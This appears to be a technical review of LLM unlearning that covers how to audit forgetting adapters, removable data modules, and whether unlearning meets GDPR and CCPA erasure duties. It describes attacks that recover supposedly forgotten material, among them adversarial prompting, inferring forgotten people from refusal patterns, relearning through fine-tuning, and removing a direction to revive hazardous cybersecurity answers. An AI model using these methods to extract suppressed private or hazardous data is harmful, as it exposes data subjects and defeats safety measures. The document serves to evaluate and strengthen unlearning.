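A forgetting adapter can pass the standard benchmarks and still leave the forgotten material recoverable while it is attached. How an auditor should test for this depends on what outsiders can do with the model. Users of a hosted chatbot can only ask questions. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also train the model on their own data. People who download a model with the adapter merged in can examine its internal activity as well.

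The auditor should also run every test on the retrained reference. A model that never saw the forget set still guesses some answers correctly, and further training can teach it new facts, so a correct answer doesn't prove that knowledge survived unlearning. Several published audits omit this comparison, which makes their headline figures hard to interpret. Even so, their results suggest that the common unlearning losses hide knowledge more often than they remove it.

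### Harder questions

Benchmarks such as TOFU and WMDP mostly test forgotten material with direct questions, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues that this may make them greatly overestimate forgetting. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) measured this overestimation in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 of TOFU's fictional authors, then had it unlearn two of them using each of four methods: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers).

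They asked each model 40 questions about the two authors, using eight styles that included role play, appeals to authority and multiple choice. Following a procedure from *REBEL* (2026), a second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the original answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

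| Model | Forget quality | Leaks, all styles (%) | Leaks, direct questions (%) | Leaks, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 |

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) brought the study to a wider audience in November. Its highest figure, 84.3%, is the share of the RMU model's 320 responses that scored above 0.2. A single fact could account for eight of those responses, so the figure is not the share of forgotten facts that came back.

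Gupta and colleagues didn't run these attacks on a retrained reference, so nobody knows what score would count as complete forgetting, except that it would be above zero. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model that had never read about him might well guess. In Kim and colleagues' tests of CURE, which used a different judge, the retrained reference leaked on 23.8% of direct questions. If the reference scored about the same here, NPO would have moved the model less than a quarter of the way from its original state to the reference, and RMU about a twentieth.

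The automated judge also makes mistakes. A person who checked ten of its decisions disagreed with three. In one case, the model said an author's father was an architect and her mother a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored this wrong answer 0.739. In another, the judge scored a correct answer 0.190, just too low to count as a leak. According to *REBEL*, such errors should mainly hide leaks, but in this small sample two of the three exaggerated them.

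The direct questions produced more leakage than the average across all prompt styles, so elaborate prompting can't explain most of the gap. The more likely explanation is that forget quality compares how probable the model makes right answers relative to wrong ones. A model can match the reference on that measure and still write out the memorised answer, so an auditor has to read the model's output.

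Translating the questions into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, in 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%). But Gupta and colleagues scored these responses by word overlap, which could miss a correct answer in a different language from the reference answer. They warn against comparing this rate directly with the others.

All four methods alter the model's own parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about adapters trained with the same losses. The Chinese news report *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes a test of an actual forgetting adapter, SMFA, for models that take images and text. Its developers train the adapter to answer "I don't know", mask the parts of the update that conflict most with retained knowledge, and merge the rest into the model. They say the model was then less able to repeat the private details accurately when asked leading questions. The report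 gives no recovery rates, and a refusal can itself reveal information.

### What refusals reveal

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, showed that outsiders can work out who or what a model was made to forget by noticing which subjects it refuses to discuss. In their example, a medical assistant refuses only when someone asks about a particular patient and HIV treatment, so an outsider can infer a connection between the two even though the assistant never states it.

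The attack needs only the model's written replies and a set of questions about retained material. It looks for names and question types that draw refusals unusually often, then focuses its remaining queries on the most suspicious combinations. Across three unlearning methods, three model families and three benchmarks, it identified the forgotten names with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every combination.

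The attack assumes that the forgotten person also appears in the retained material, so the attacker starts with a list that includes the right name. Finding an unknown private individual among millions would be much harder, but a journalist or an employer with a short list of names wouldn't have to. Au and colleagues also found that the usual forget-set scores didn't predict how easily their attack worked, so a publisher can't rely on those scores to rule it out.

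A reference model retrained without the forgotten person's data would answer questions about that person as it would about any stranger. An auditor can test for this by asking the same questions about forgotten, retained and invented people. If the model refuses noticeably more often for forgotten people than for invented ones, the adapter has made the forgotten people identifiable. Adapters that learn a fixed refusal, including SMFA and those used by LUMoE, seem especially prone to this problem.

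### Further training

Someone who can train a model may be able to restore the knowledge an adapter suppresses without detaching the adapter. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in BLADE. Ordinary fine-tuning can also restore forgotten material by accident, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* investigated which kind of harmless training text restores the most.

Earlier researchers had concluded that training on text about the unlearned topic was the most effective way to restore the knowledge. But they had trained for one pass over datasets of different sizes, so models trained for more steps on the larger ones. When the number of steps was equal and recovery was measured at its peak, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On a Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the characters.

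The paper then separated topic from sentence form. It made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether the model could give an author's full name when told their birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same format, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember. The paper measured the similarity of two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

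$$1 - \frac{\text{single-character edits needed to turn } s_1 \text{ into } s_2}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-format set and 0.23 for the same-author set.

The same-format set restored more names than the same-author set with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author set restored no names, even though it contained the forgotten ones, while the same-format set restored names within a few updates. This supports the paper's view that shared sentence structure accounts for most of the recovery. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest but was also the most vulnerable, and the model eventually recovered all of them.

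A full name is hard to guess from a birthday and a city, so these recoveries are good evidence that the names were still in the weights. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning. This reduced recovery, sped up forgetting and did less damage to other abilities. It would take a publisher little extra work to do the same before training an adapter, though the experiments didn't test detachable adapters.

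Relearning tests are less convincing when the training data could have taught the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, which can hide whether the original knowledge survived. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that could not be inferred from them. Accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

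The same objection applies to the image-model tests in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. The paper reports that 100 steps of new LoRA training revived Van Gogh's style, including in a model erased with SPM. It also reports an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the random noise from which the model generates an image. This attack brought back erased concepts across eight erasure methods. But a LoRA can teach an image generator a style it has never seen, and the noise attack starts from a picture of the erased subject. Without a control model that never learned the concept, neither test can show how much of the recovered concept came from the old weights.

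The survey *SoK* used a retrained model as the control in a test on a small image classifier. The test allowed limited changes to the weights and compared how far each unlearned model and the control recovered. Gradient ascent and an influence-function method both departed significantly from the retrained model, while fine-tuning stayed close. *SoK* concludes that auditors should judge forgetting at nearby weight settings as well as the current one.

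### Internal traces

An auditor with access to the weights can look for knowledge that the model holds but doesn't express. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using public models unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking for a letter from A to D. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

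Unlearning hid the knowledge in two ways. In some models, including those with the lowest multiple-choice scores, cybersecurity text disrupted the internal computation. In others, including those unlearned by gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was suppressed just before the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

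The affected methods included K-FADE, whose forgetting update had transferred well to fine-tuned models in McKinney and colleagues' tests. For K-FADE and another method, CUT, removing a single direction from the model's internal activity raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A forgetting update can therefore transfer to other models even when the knowledge it suppresses is easy to recover.

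Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn this sort of inspection into a score between 0 and 1. Activation patching means copying one model's internal state into another while it runs. The method uses three models: the original, the retrained reference and the unlearned model. For each forgotten fact, it works as follows:

1. Give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of the key words, such as a name.
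2. Run the reference on the same text, copy its state at one layer into the original model, and record how far the log-probability falls. Call this drop Δ_ref. A large drop means that the original held information at that layer that the reference lacks. Ignore layers where the drop is 0.05 or less.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's state, and call the drop Δ_unl.
4. Divide Δ_unl by Δ_ref and limit the result to the range 0 to 1. Average these ratios over the layers, giving each layer a weight of Δ_ref.

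Suppose two layers hold the fact, with reference drops of 2.0 and 0.5. If the unlearned model's states cause drops of 0.4 and 0.5, the ratios are 0.2 and 1, and the score is

$$\frac{2.0 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1}{2.0 + 0.5} = 0.36$$

The second layer matches the reference, but the first still holds most of the fact. An output test can miss this if the unlearned model's later layers block the answer. Patching avoids this problem by inserting the unlearned model's activations into the original model, which can still use the information.

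Lee, Kim and Jo compared the score with 19 other measures on small Llama models and TOFU. The first column below shows how well each measure separated models trained on the forget set from models that never saw it, where 0.5 is chance. The second compares how much one pass of retraining on the forget set changed the measure in unlearned models and in the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Detects training on the forget set | Agreement after relearning |
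|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 0.971 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.203 |
| ROUGE with adversarial prompts | 0.757 | 0.183 |

The truth ratio is nearly as good as patching at recognising a model that never saw the data. But when it indicates that an unlearned model is clean, retraining that model usually changes its truth ratio very differently from how retraining changes the reference model's, which suggests that the measure missed something. The patching score does much better on this test, but it requires a retrained reference model, and its designers ran the comparison themselves.

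When an adapter starts partway through the network, the layers before it are unchanged, so they always score zero. If those layers carried 40% of the weight for some fact, the score for that fact could never exceed 0.6, however well the adapter suppressed the fact in the output.

### Whether low rank makes the forgetting shallower

A low-rank update leaves most directions in each weight matrix untouched, so an adapter seems likely to produce shallower forgetting than full retraining. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Qwen3.5-27B, checking whether the model kept the facts needed to work out a forgotten one. For example, a model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that they have the same father.

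They chose 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books and listed the chains of other facts that supported each one. A chain scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, it scores 1 minus the ratio of the model's confidence in the chain after unlearning to its confidence before. A negative score means the model became more confident. They trained once on the target facts alone and once on the target facts plus a small set of supporting facts, chosen to break every chain they had found while damaging other knowledge as little as possible.

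| Loss | All weights, targets only | LoRA, targets only | All weights, with supporting facts | LoRA, with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.109 | 0.926 | 0.789 |
| NPO | 0.794 | −0.168 | 0.926 | 0.337 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.083 | 0.905 | 0.141 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain-set training | 0.839 | −0.643 | 0.936 | 0.548 |
| NPO plus retain-set training | 0.555 | −0.377 | 0.883 | −0.051 |

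LoRA left the supporting chains more intact with every loss function, but this doesn't measure whether the model still recalled the target facts directly. When the forget set contained only the target facts, the full-weight runs scored well because they damaged related facts outside that set. Much of that damage is a fault if the standard is a retrained model, since a model retrained without one sentence about Ron and Ginny could still name their father.

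The LoRA runs were also probably undertrained. Wang, Niu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ when training all the weights, whereas Abitante and colleagues describe rates of around 10⁻⁴ as usual for LoRA. In most runs, the LoRA models' answers about neighbouring facts also changed less, as one would expect if training had changed the models less overall.

The fairest comparison in the data is gradient ascent with the supporting facts included, because the LoRA and full-weight models did similar damage to neighbouring facts, keeping their original answers on 73.0% and 74.5% of them. The LoRA model still broke the chains less thoroughly than the full-weight model (0.789 compared with 0.926) and had a lower reasoning score (0.622 compared with 0.886). This suggests that low rank hurts unlearning, but the evidence comes from one model and one loss.

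Earlier comparisons of LoRA with full-weight training, such as those by Cha and colleagues and by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, reached opposite conclusions. They measured the models' answers and retained abilities, so they don't show how hard it is to recover the forgotten knowledge.

A rank-16 adapter might be easy to undo because another rank-16 update can cancel it exactly, but this is conjecture. K-FADE changes full matrices, yet removing one direction from the model's activity exposed most of the answers, so full-weight unlearning can evidently be just as shallow. Among the LoRA runs with supporting facts, changing the loss moved the score from −0.051 to 0.789, a wider range than the gap between LoRA and full-weight training for four of the five losses. The loss and the amount of training probably matter at least as much as the rank. Testing this would require tuning adapters of several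 ranks and a full-weight version until they matched on forgetting and retained ability, then running the same relearning test on all of them.

### A minimum test set for accepting an adapter

A publisher who can't afford a retrained reference can use the usual small substitute, two copies of the base fine-tuned with and without some invented records, and train an adapter by the same recipe to make the first copy forget. A model may lose recently added facts more easily than facts from its original training, so the publisher should also run the question tests on the real forget set. A reasonable minimum would be:

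1. **Questions.** Ask about each forgotten fact directly, in several rewordings, indirectly without the person's name, under adversarial prompting and in other languages. Give the adapted model and the reference the same number of attempts, and have people check a random sample of the scores. Accept the adapter only if its leak rate exceeds the reference's by no more than a margin fixed in advance.
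2. **Refusals.** Compare refusal rates for forgotten, retained and invented names. The forgotten and invented names should be hard to tell apart.
3. **Answer probabilities.** Rank the full text of right and wrong answers instead of relying on multiple-choice letters.
4. **Relearning on other forgotten facts.** Train on half of the forgotten facts and test the other half, after checking that nobody could infer one half from the other. Give the reference the same training, and report the highest recovery at any step.
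5. **Relearning on harmless text.** Repeat the training with text that has the same sentence structure as the forget set but none of its content.
6. **Internal depth.** Calculate the patching score where a reference exists, and report it layer by layer so that readers can see what the adapter leaves untouched.

A host that offers only a chatbot could accept an adapter that passes the first two tests, plus the third if the host reveals token probabilities. A fine-tuning service also needs both relearning tests, and a publisher who releases merged weights needs all six. Each test should use the model in the form outsiders will receive.

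## Putting the deletable data in the adapter instead

Detaching a forgetting adapter brings the suppressed knowledge back, because the base model still has it. A developer who knows in advance which data might need to be deleted can instead train the base model without that data and train only a removable module on it. With a LoRA, each layer still computes Wx + BAx, but the data has influenced only BA. Removing BA leaves a model that was never trained on the data, as the strict definition of unlearning requires.

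Removing the adapter deletes everything in it at once, but most requests concern one person's records among thousands. The developer could retrain the adapter on the remaining records, but a single adapter would need all its fine-tuning repeated for every request. Researchers have therefore split the data among several adapters, so that each deletion affects only a small part of the training.

### One adapter per shard

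SISA, a 2021 method for exact unlearning, divides the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model whose shard held it. With large language models, though, combining answers means running one model per shard for every question.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation*, avoid this by merging adapters instead of answers. They call the method Adapter Partition and Aggregation (APA). Their model reads which films or books a person liked and disliked, then predicts whether the person would like another one. APA works as follows:

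1. Run every training example through the original model and group examples with similar internal representations into shards. If the nearest shard is full, use the nearest one with room.
2. Train one LoRA on each shard, always starting from the same frozen base.
3. When a question arrives, find the most similar examples in a separate validation set and measure each adapter's average error on them.
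4. Merge the adapters, giving more weight to those with lower errors, and run the model once.
5. When someone asks for a deletion, remove the record and retrain only the adapter for its shard.

If adapter k has an average error of e_k, its weight in the merge is

$$\omega_k = \frac{\exp(-\tau e_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-\tau e_j)}$$

With APA's setting of τ = 1,000, an adapter whose error is 0.001 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose error is 0.01 lower gets about 22,000 times. APA therefore often comes close to choosing a single adapter, which may be why averaging A and B separately gave similar results to averaging the products BA.

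The APA experiments used 1,024 training examples from each of two datasets, split into four shards of 256. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a liked item above a disliked one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Books | Films |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter retrained on all the data | 0.674 | 0.743 |
| SISA | 0.673 | 0.704 |
| APA, factors averaged | 0.683 | 0.726 |
| APA, products averaged | 0.685 | 0.726 |

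APA lost some accuracy on films and gained a little on books, but with only 1,000 test examples per dataset, differences this small could be chance. Retraining one film adapter took 10,335 seconds (just under three hours), which was 3.96 times faster than retraining on all the data. Merging the adapters added about 0.02 seconds to each prediction. Accuracy was about the same with shards of 256 and 512 examples, but clearly lower with shards of 128.

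Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe APA as exact, but Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that the shards depend on all the data, so removing one record can move other people's records to different shards. Strictly exact deletion might then mean repeating the whole process. Random shards avoid this problem, but they cut APA's score on books from 0.683 to 0.650, below that of a single adapter. The old grouping probably reveals very little about a deleted record. Still, a developer who promises exact deletion should assign each record by a rule that doesn't depend on the other records, such as the customer or the month it came from.

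### What a deletion costs

Suppose a developer splits the data into 20 equal shards, and training time is proportional to the amount of data. One deletion then means retraining one adapter, or 5% of the total adapter training. If a batch of r requests falls on the shards at random, the expected share to retrain is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^r$$

This comes to 23% for 5 requests, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. Once every shard contains at least one record to delete, the developer has to retrain all 20 adapters, so splitting the data saves no work. One person can cause this with a single request if their records are spread over all the shards, so it helps to keep each person's data together. It also helps to group the records that people are most likely to withdraw.

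*U-CAN* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining for every deletion request as often impractical. Its method instead weakens the parts of the data-holding adapter that respond most strongly to the forget set. The deletion is then only approximate, which gives up the main advantage of keeping the data in a module.

### Switching layers off instead of retraining

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T (sequence-aware sharded sliced training), which can delete data exactly without immediate retraining. It is designed for services that can't stop while a component retrains. S3T divides each shard into slices and trains the adapter in stages. The first stage trains a LoRA on the model's last layer using slice 1. The next stage freezes that LoRA and trains one on the preceding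 layer using slices 1 and 2. Training continues this way through the remaining slices.

The LoRA from stage 3 depends only on slices 1 to 3. To delete a record in slice 3, the developer switches off the LoRAs from stage 3 onwards, which leaves exactly the model that existed after stage 2. But the model also loses what it learned from the rest of slice 3 and from every later slice. Deleting a record from slice 1 requires disabling the whole adapter.

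S3T reduces this loss by training several copies of the adapter with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2-3-4-1 copy can still use slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 2, the 3-4-1-2 copy can still use slices 3 and 4. The developer has to retrain from scratch only when every shard has run out of usable copies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that training more copies than there are slices doesn't increase the expected number of deletions before then.

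Training in stages did little harm to Llama models learning to follow instructions. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 43.6 with staged training and 43.3 with ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama-2-13B scored 51.6 and 51.8. But instruction-following is mostly about style, so these scores don't show how well the adapters would store a company's documents. The deletion tests used image classifiers. Across 1,000 requests on one image dataset, SISA spent 2.8 times as long on deletions as S3T, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long as S3T.

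### Language models with removable knowledge

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, tested whether adapters can store documents. They took about a million web pages from 21 websites and trained a separate rank-64 LoRA for each site, using four language models of about 7 billion parameters. For each question, a retriever chooses the adapter that seems most relevant from those the user is permitted to use. Deleting a page means retraining the adapter for its site. They put the adapter's size at less than 0.1% of the base model's parameters, but rank-64 adapters on every linear layer of Llama-2-7B would be about 2.4%.

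They gave each model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half (lower is better). Mistral-7B scored 1.4 with the correct adapter, 1.9 with the retriever's choice and 28.2 when the correct adapter was excluded. The adapters had clearly learned the pages. But combining them worked badly. Averaging the retriever's top two choices raised Mistral's perplexity to 34.8.

The retriever ranked the correct adapter first only 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. These mistakes matter less than those of a gate on a forgetting adapter, because picking the wrong data module usually just makes the answer worse.

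*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses larger modules and can combine several of them for each token. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks and trains the copy, called an expert, on their own data. The original blocks and the attention layers stay frozen, so every expert learns to work with the same public model. A router then chooses which experts process each token. It has one row of numbers for each expert, so the developer can remove an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and row.

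They compared this with ordinary joint training on public text, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 |

Keeping the data separable lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with joint training on all of it, though some of that gap may come from the extra compute. In a larger version with seven private datasets, removing the news expert lowered the score for writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

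Shi and colleagues also tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents by prompting the model with the first 32 tokens of each. They recovered 0.7% of the documents with the mathematics expert in place, compared with 0.1% from a public model that wasn't trained on them. Removing the expert should lower the rate to about 0.1%, because none of the remaining experts was trained on those documents.

In the router, each expert's row starts as the average embedding of its owner's documents, and *MetaMoE* (2026) treats sharing that average as a privacy risk in itself. The optional tuning step adjusts all the rows together, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. The remaining rows could therefore keep a faint trace of a departed owner, and exact deletion would require repeating the tuning without the text chosen for that owner. Skipping the tuning lowers performance by 1.1 points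 in the table.

FlexOlmo's experts have 4.3 billion parameters each, far more than a typical adapter. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compressed six of them into LoRAs with PHLoRA, the extraction method described earlier. This cut the combined model from 33.3 billion parameters to 10.8 billion and raised its average benchmark score from 45.5 to 47.2, but the benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, not news writing or programming. The best combination used a rank-1 news adapter, which can store very little knowledge about news. Compression may have raised the general scores partly by discarding specialised knowledge that the experts were meant to add.

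### Limits of removable modules

The developer has to decide before training which data someone might later withdraw. Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to separate news from the public web text. Any article the classifier missed would have gone into the public model and stayed there even after the news expert was removed.

Removable modules also don't cover what an existing base model learned in pretraining. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state this assumption openly. It probably also matters in the AdapterSwap experiment, because the base models may have been pretrained on some of the same public web pages that Fleshman and colleagues used to train the adapters.

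Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge out of a base model after pretraining. Their method, REX, adds new experts to a model that already has several, then trains the model to use the new experts for hazardous text but not for ordinary text. Removing the new experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed its MMLU score by less than 3 points.

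Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and the shared weights, so REX also includes a light round of RMU. After further training on 250 million tokens, biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best competing method. But in REX, the developer does this training with the removable experts attached and removes them afterwards. The result therefore applies to a developer's own later training, and someone who fine-tunes the public version might recover more. Designs that separate knowledge during pretraining would address the problem more directly, but they require training a new base model from scratch.

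Deleting a module also doesn't delete copies of it in backups, old checkpoints or other people's downloads. Even exact retraining leaves the data exposed if an earlier version survives, as Wu and colleagues showed by comparing models from before and after a deletion.

Accuracy can fall sharply when a developer merges many small modules. When Kuo and colleagues trained one module for each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and merged the modules, the average probability of the correct answer fell to 0.09. Their method, SIFT-Masks, raised it to 0.94 by storing a mask for each author that records which weights that author's module changed. For a question about that author, the model applies only those parts of the merged update. This requires knowing which author each question concerns, and 500 masks take about as much storage as 16 full models.

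To delete an author, the developer subtracts that author's module from the merged model and discards the mask. SIFT-Masks saves space by not keeping the individual modules, so the developer has to recreate that module first. Exact subtraction is therefore possible only if the developer still has the original data and can reproduce the same weights exactly by retraining.

### Choosing between the two

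A forgetting adapter suits knowledge that is already in the base, and a removable data module suits data added later. A hospital that wants to fine-tune an open model on patient notes should put the notes in removable modules, with each patient's notes in a single shard. It can then honour a deletion request by retraining one adapter without that patient's notes and destroying the old copies. If the base can reproduce something about the patient from the public web, retraining that adapter won't remove it, and the hospital needs a forgetting adapter or a different base. When the same details are in both the base and the module, the hospital should retrain the module first, then test the forgetting adapter alongside the new version.

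## Whether it meets data-protection duties to erase

No data-protection authority appears to have ruled on whether a forgetting adapter satisfies a legal duty to erase someone's data, and the main European guidance doesn't mention adapters. Under the most plausible reading of that guidance, an adapter can be acceptable when a company hosts the model and retraining would cost too much. It is very unlikely to be enough when the public can still download the original weights.

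The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw consent, when they successfully object to its use, or when the use was unlawful. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a ground applies and no exception does, the controller clearly has to delete the person's records from its training data. It is much less clear what the controller must do about a model already trained on them.

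### Whether the weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models don't store personal data. According to the paper, a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns only that "ller" is likely to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The authority concluded that word fragments and the statistical links between them don't do this.

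It also had to explain why attackers can sometimes get training text out of a model. It answered that a matching output might be a coincidence, and that checking requires access to the training data. It added that the court considers only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort, while extraction attacks might be unlawful and take disproportionate effort. On this view, data-protection law doesn't apply to storing a language model, and people can demand erasure only of the inputs and outputs of the system built around it.

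Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different approach. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain any person's training data from it, either by extracting the data directly or by asking the model questions, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. The EDPB adds that information can relate to a person even when a machine stores it in encoded form.

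The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better. A compressed document contains no readable names either, but anyone can unpack it. The patient-record experiment described earlier showed that attackers can sometimes recover personal data from a fine-tuned model in much the same way. Other authorities lean towards the EDPB's view. The authority in Baden-Württemberg accepted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. France's authority, the CNIL, considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

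The law on this question is still unsettled. The EDPB addressed its opinion to the authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it, but a court could disagree with it. When the Hamburg authority published its paper, the Court of Justice had not ruled on whether language models store personal data.

Under the EDPB's test, the effect of a forgetting adapter depends on who can access the weights. The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and it accepts that a public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. It also recognises that some measures make data harder to obtain through queries but no harder to extract directly. A detachable adapter on a public base model is one such measure, because people are reasonably likely to load the base without it.

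California's AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. A publisher could argue that a model with the adapter attached is no longer capable of outputting a particular person's details, but the base model alone still would be. The state's regulations describe deletion as permanently erasing the information from existing systems, deidentifying it or aggregating it, but don't mention suppressing it.

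AB 1008 may affect fewer models than its wording suggests. The CCPA's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the Act excludes much publicly available information, so text scraped from public websites will often fall outside it. Where the right does apply, the business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it needs them. (Bogen and colleagues describe these as business days, but the regulations count calendar days.)

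### Whether suppression counts as erasure

Bogen and colleagues argue that whether unlearning meets a duty to erase depends on what the law is meant to fix. If the law requires a company to take someone's data out of training, anything short of retraining or an equivalent guarantee would probably fail, but if the concern is what the model outputs, suppression may be enough. They note that lawyers still debate how Article 17 applies to trained models.

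One request can raise both concerns. If someone never agreed to the training, suppressing the model's output doesn't address that objection. Retraining without their data may not prevent exposure either. If a user supplies the person's age and address, the retrained model might still correctly guess their illness from what it learned about similar people.

The closest precedent for suppression that Bogen and colleagues discuss is a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on Google's search results. Google had to remove certain links from the European versions of its search engine, using measures that would prevent people from reaching them by searching for the name of the person concerned, or at least "seriously discourage" it. It didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage. They expect efforts to suppress training data to face a similar test of reasonable effort, which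 might depend on how hard it is to extract the information afterwards.

This precedent fits a hosted chatbot better than a published model. The court was mainly deciding whether Google had to remove links worldwide, and other publishers owned the pages behind those links. A company that offers the base weights for download distributes the copies itself.

The EDPB's test may support a better argument for suppression, although the EDPB doesn't make it. The test is whether anyone can obtain the data, so the weights don't have to match those of a model that never saw it. Suppose a company merges a forgetting adapter into its model, destroys the old base and the adapter file, and shows that nobody using reasonable means can recover a person's data. The merged weights would then arguably no longer contain her personal data, even though her records helped shape them.

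Few adapters are likely to meet that standard today. Adversarial questions and brief further training have recovered a lot of supposedly erased material from models unlearned with similar methods. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

The EDPB mentions unlearning when discussing "legitimate interest", which many companies claim to justify training on personal data. They have to balance that interest against the rights of the people concerned. The EDPB lists techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training among the extra safeguards that can count in the company's favour, but stresses that these are separate from what the GDPR already requires. A company could therefore cite a forgetting adapter when defending its right to use the model, but this doesn't mean the EDPB accepts one as erasure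 under Article 17.

### How much cost matters

The duty to erase in Article 17(1) has no exception for cost, but the CNIL allows companies to take cost into account. It reasons in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that erasure usually follows from a person's objection, which already involves weighing their rights against the company's reasons for continuing to use the data. The CNIL would weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosure against the practical difficulty and expense of the remedy.

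In one of the CNIL's two examples, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that accurately describes the functions of people in public life, and retraining would be very expensive. The company can in principle refuse. In the other, an insurance model reveals how much one person received in a settlement, and the company must in principle offer a solution.

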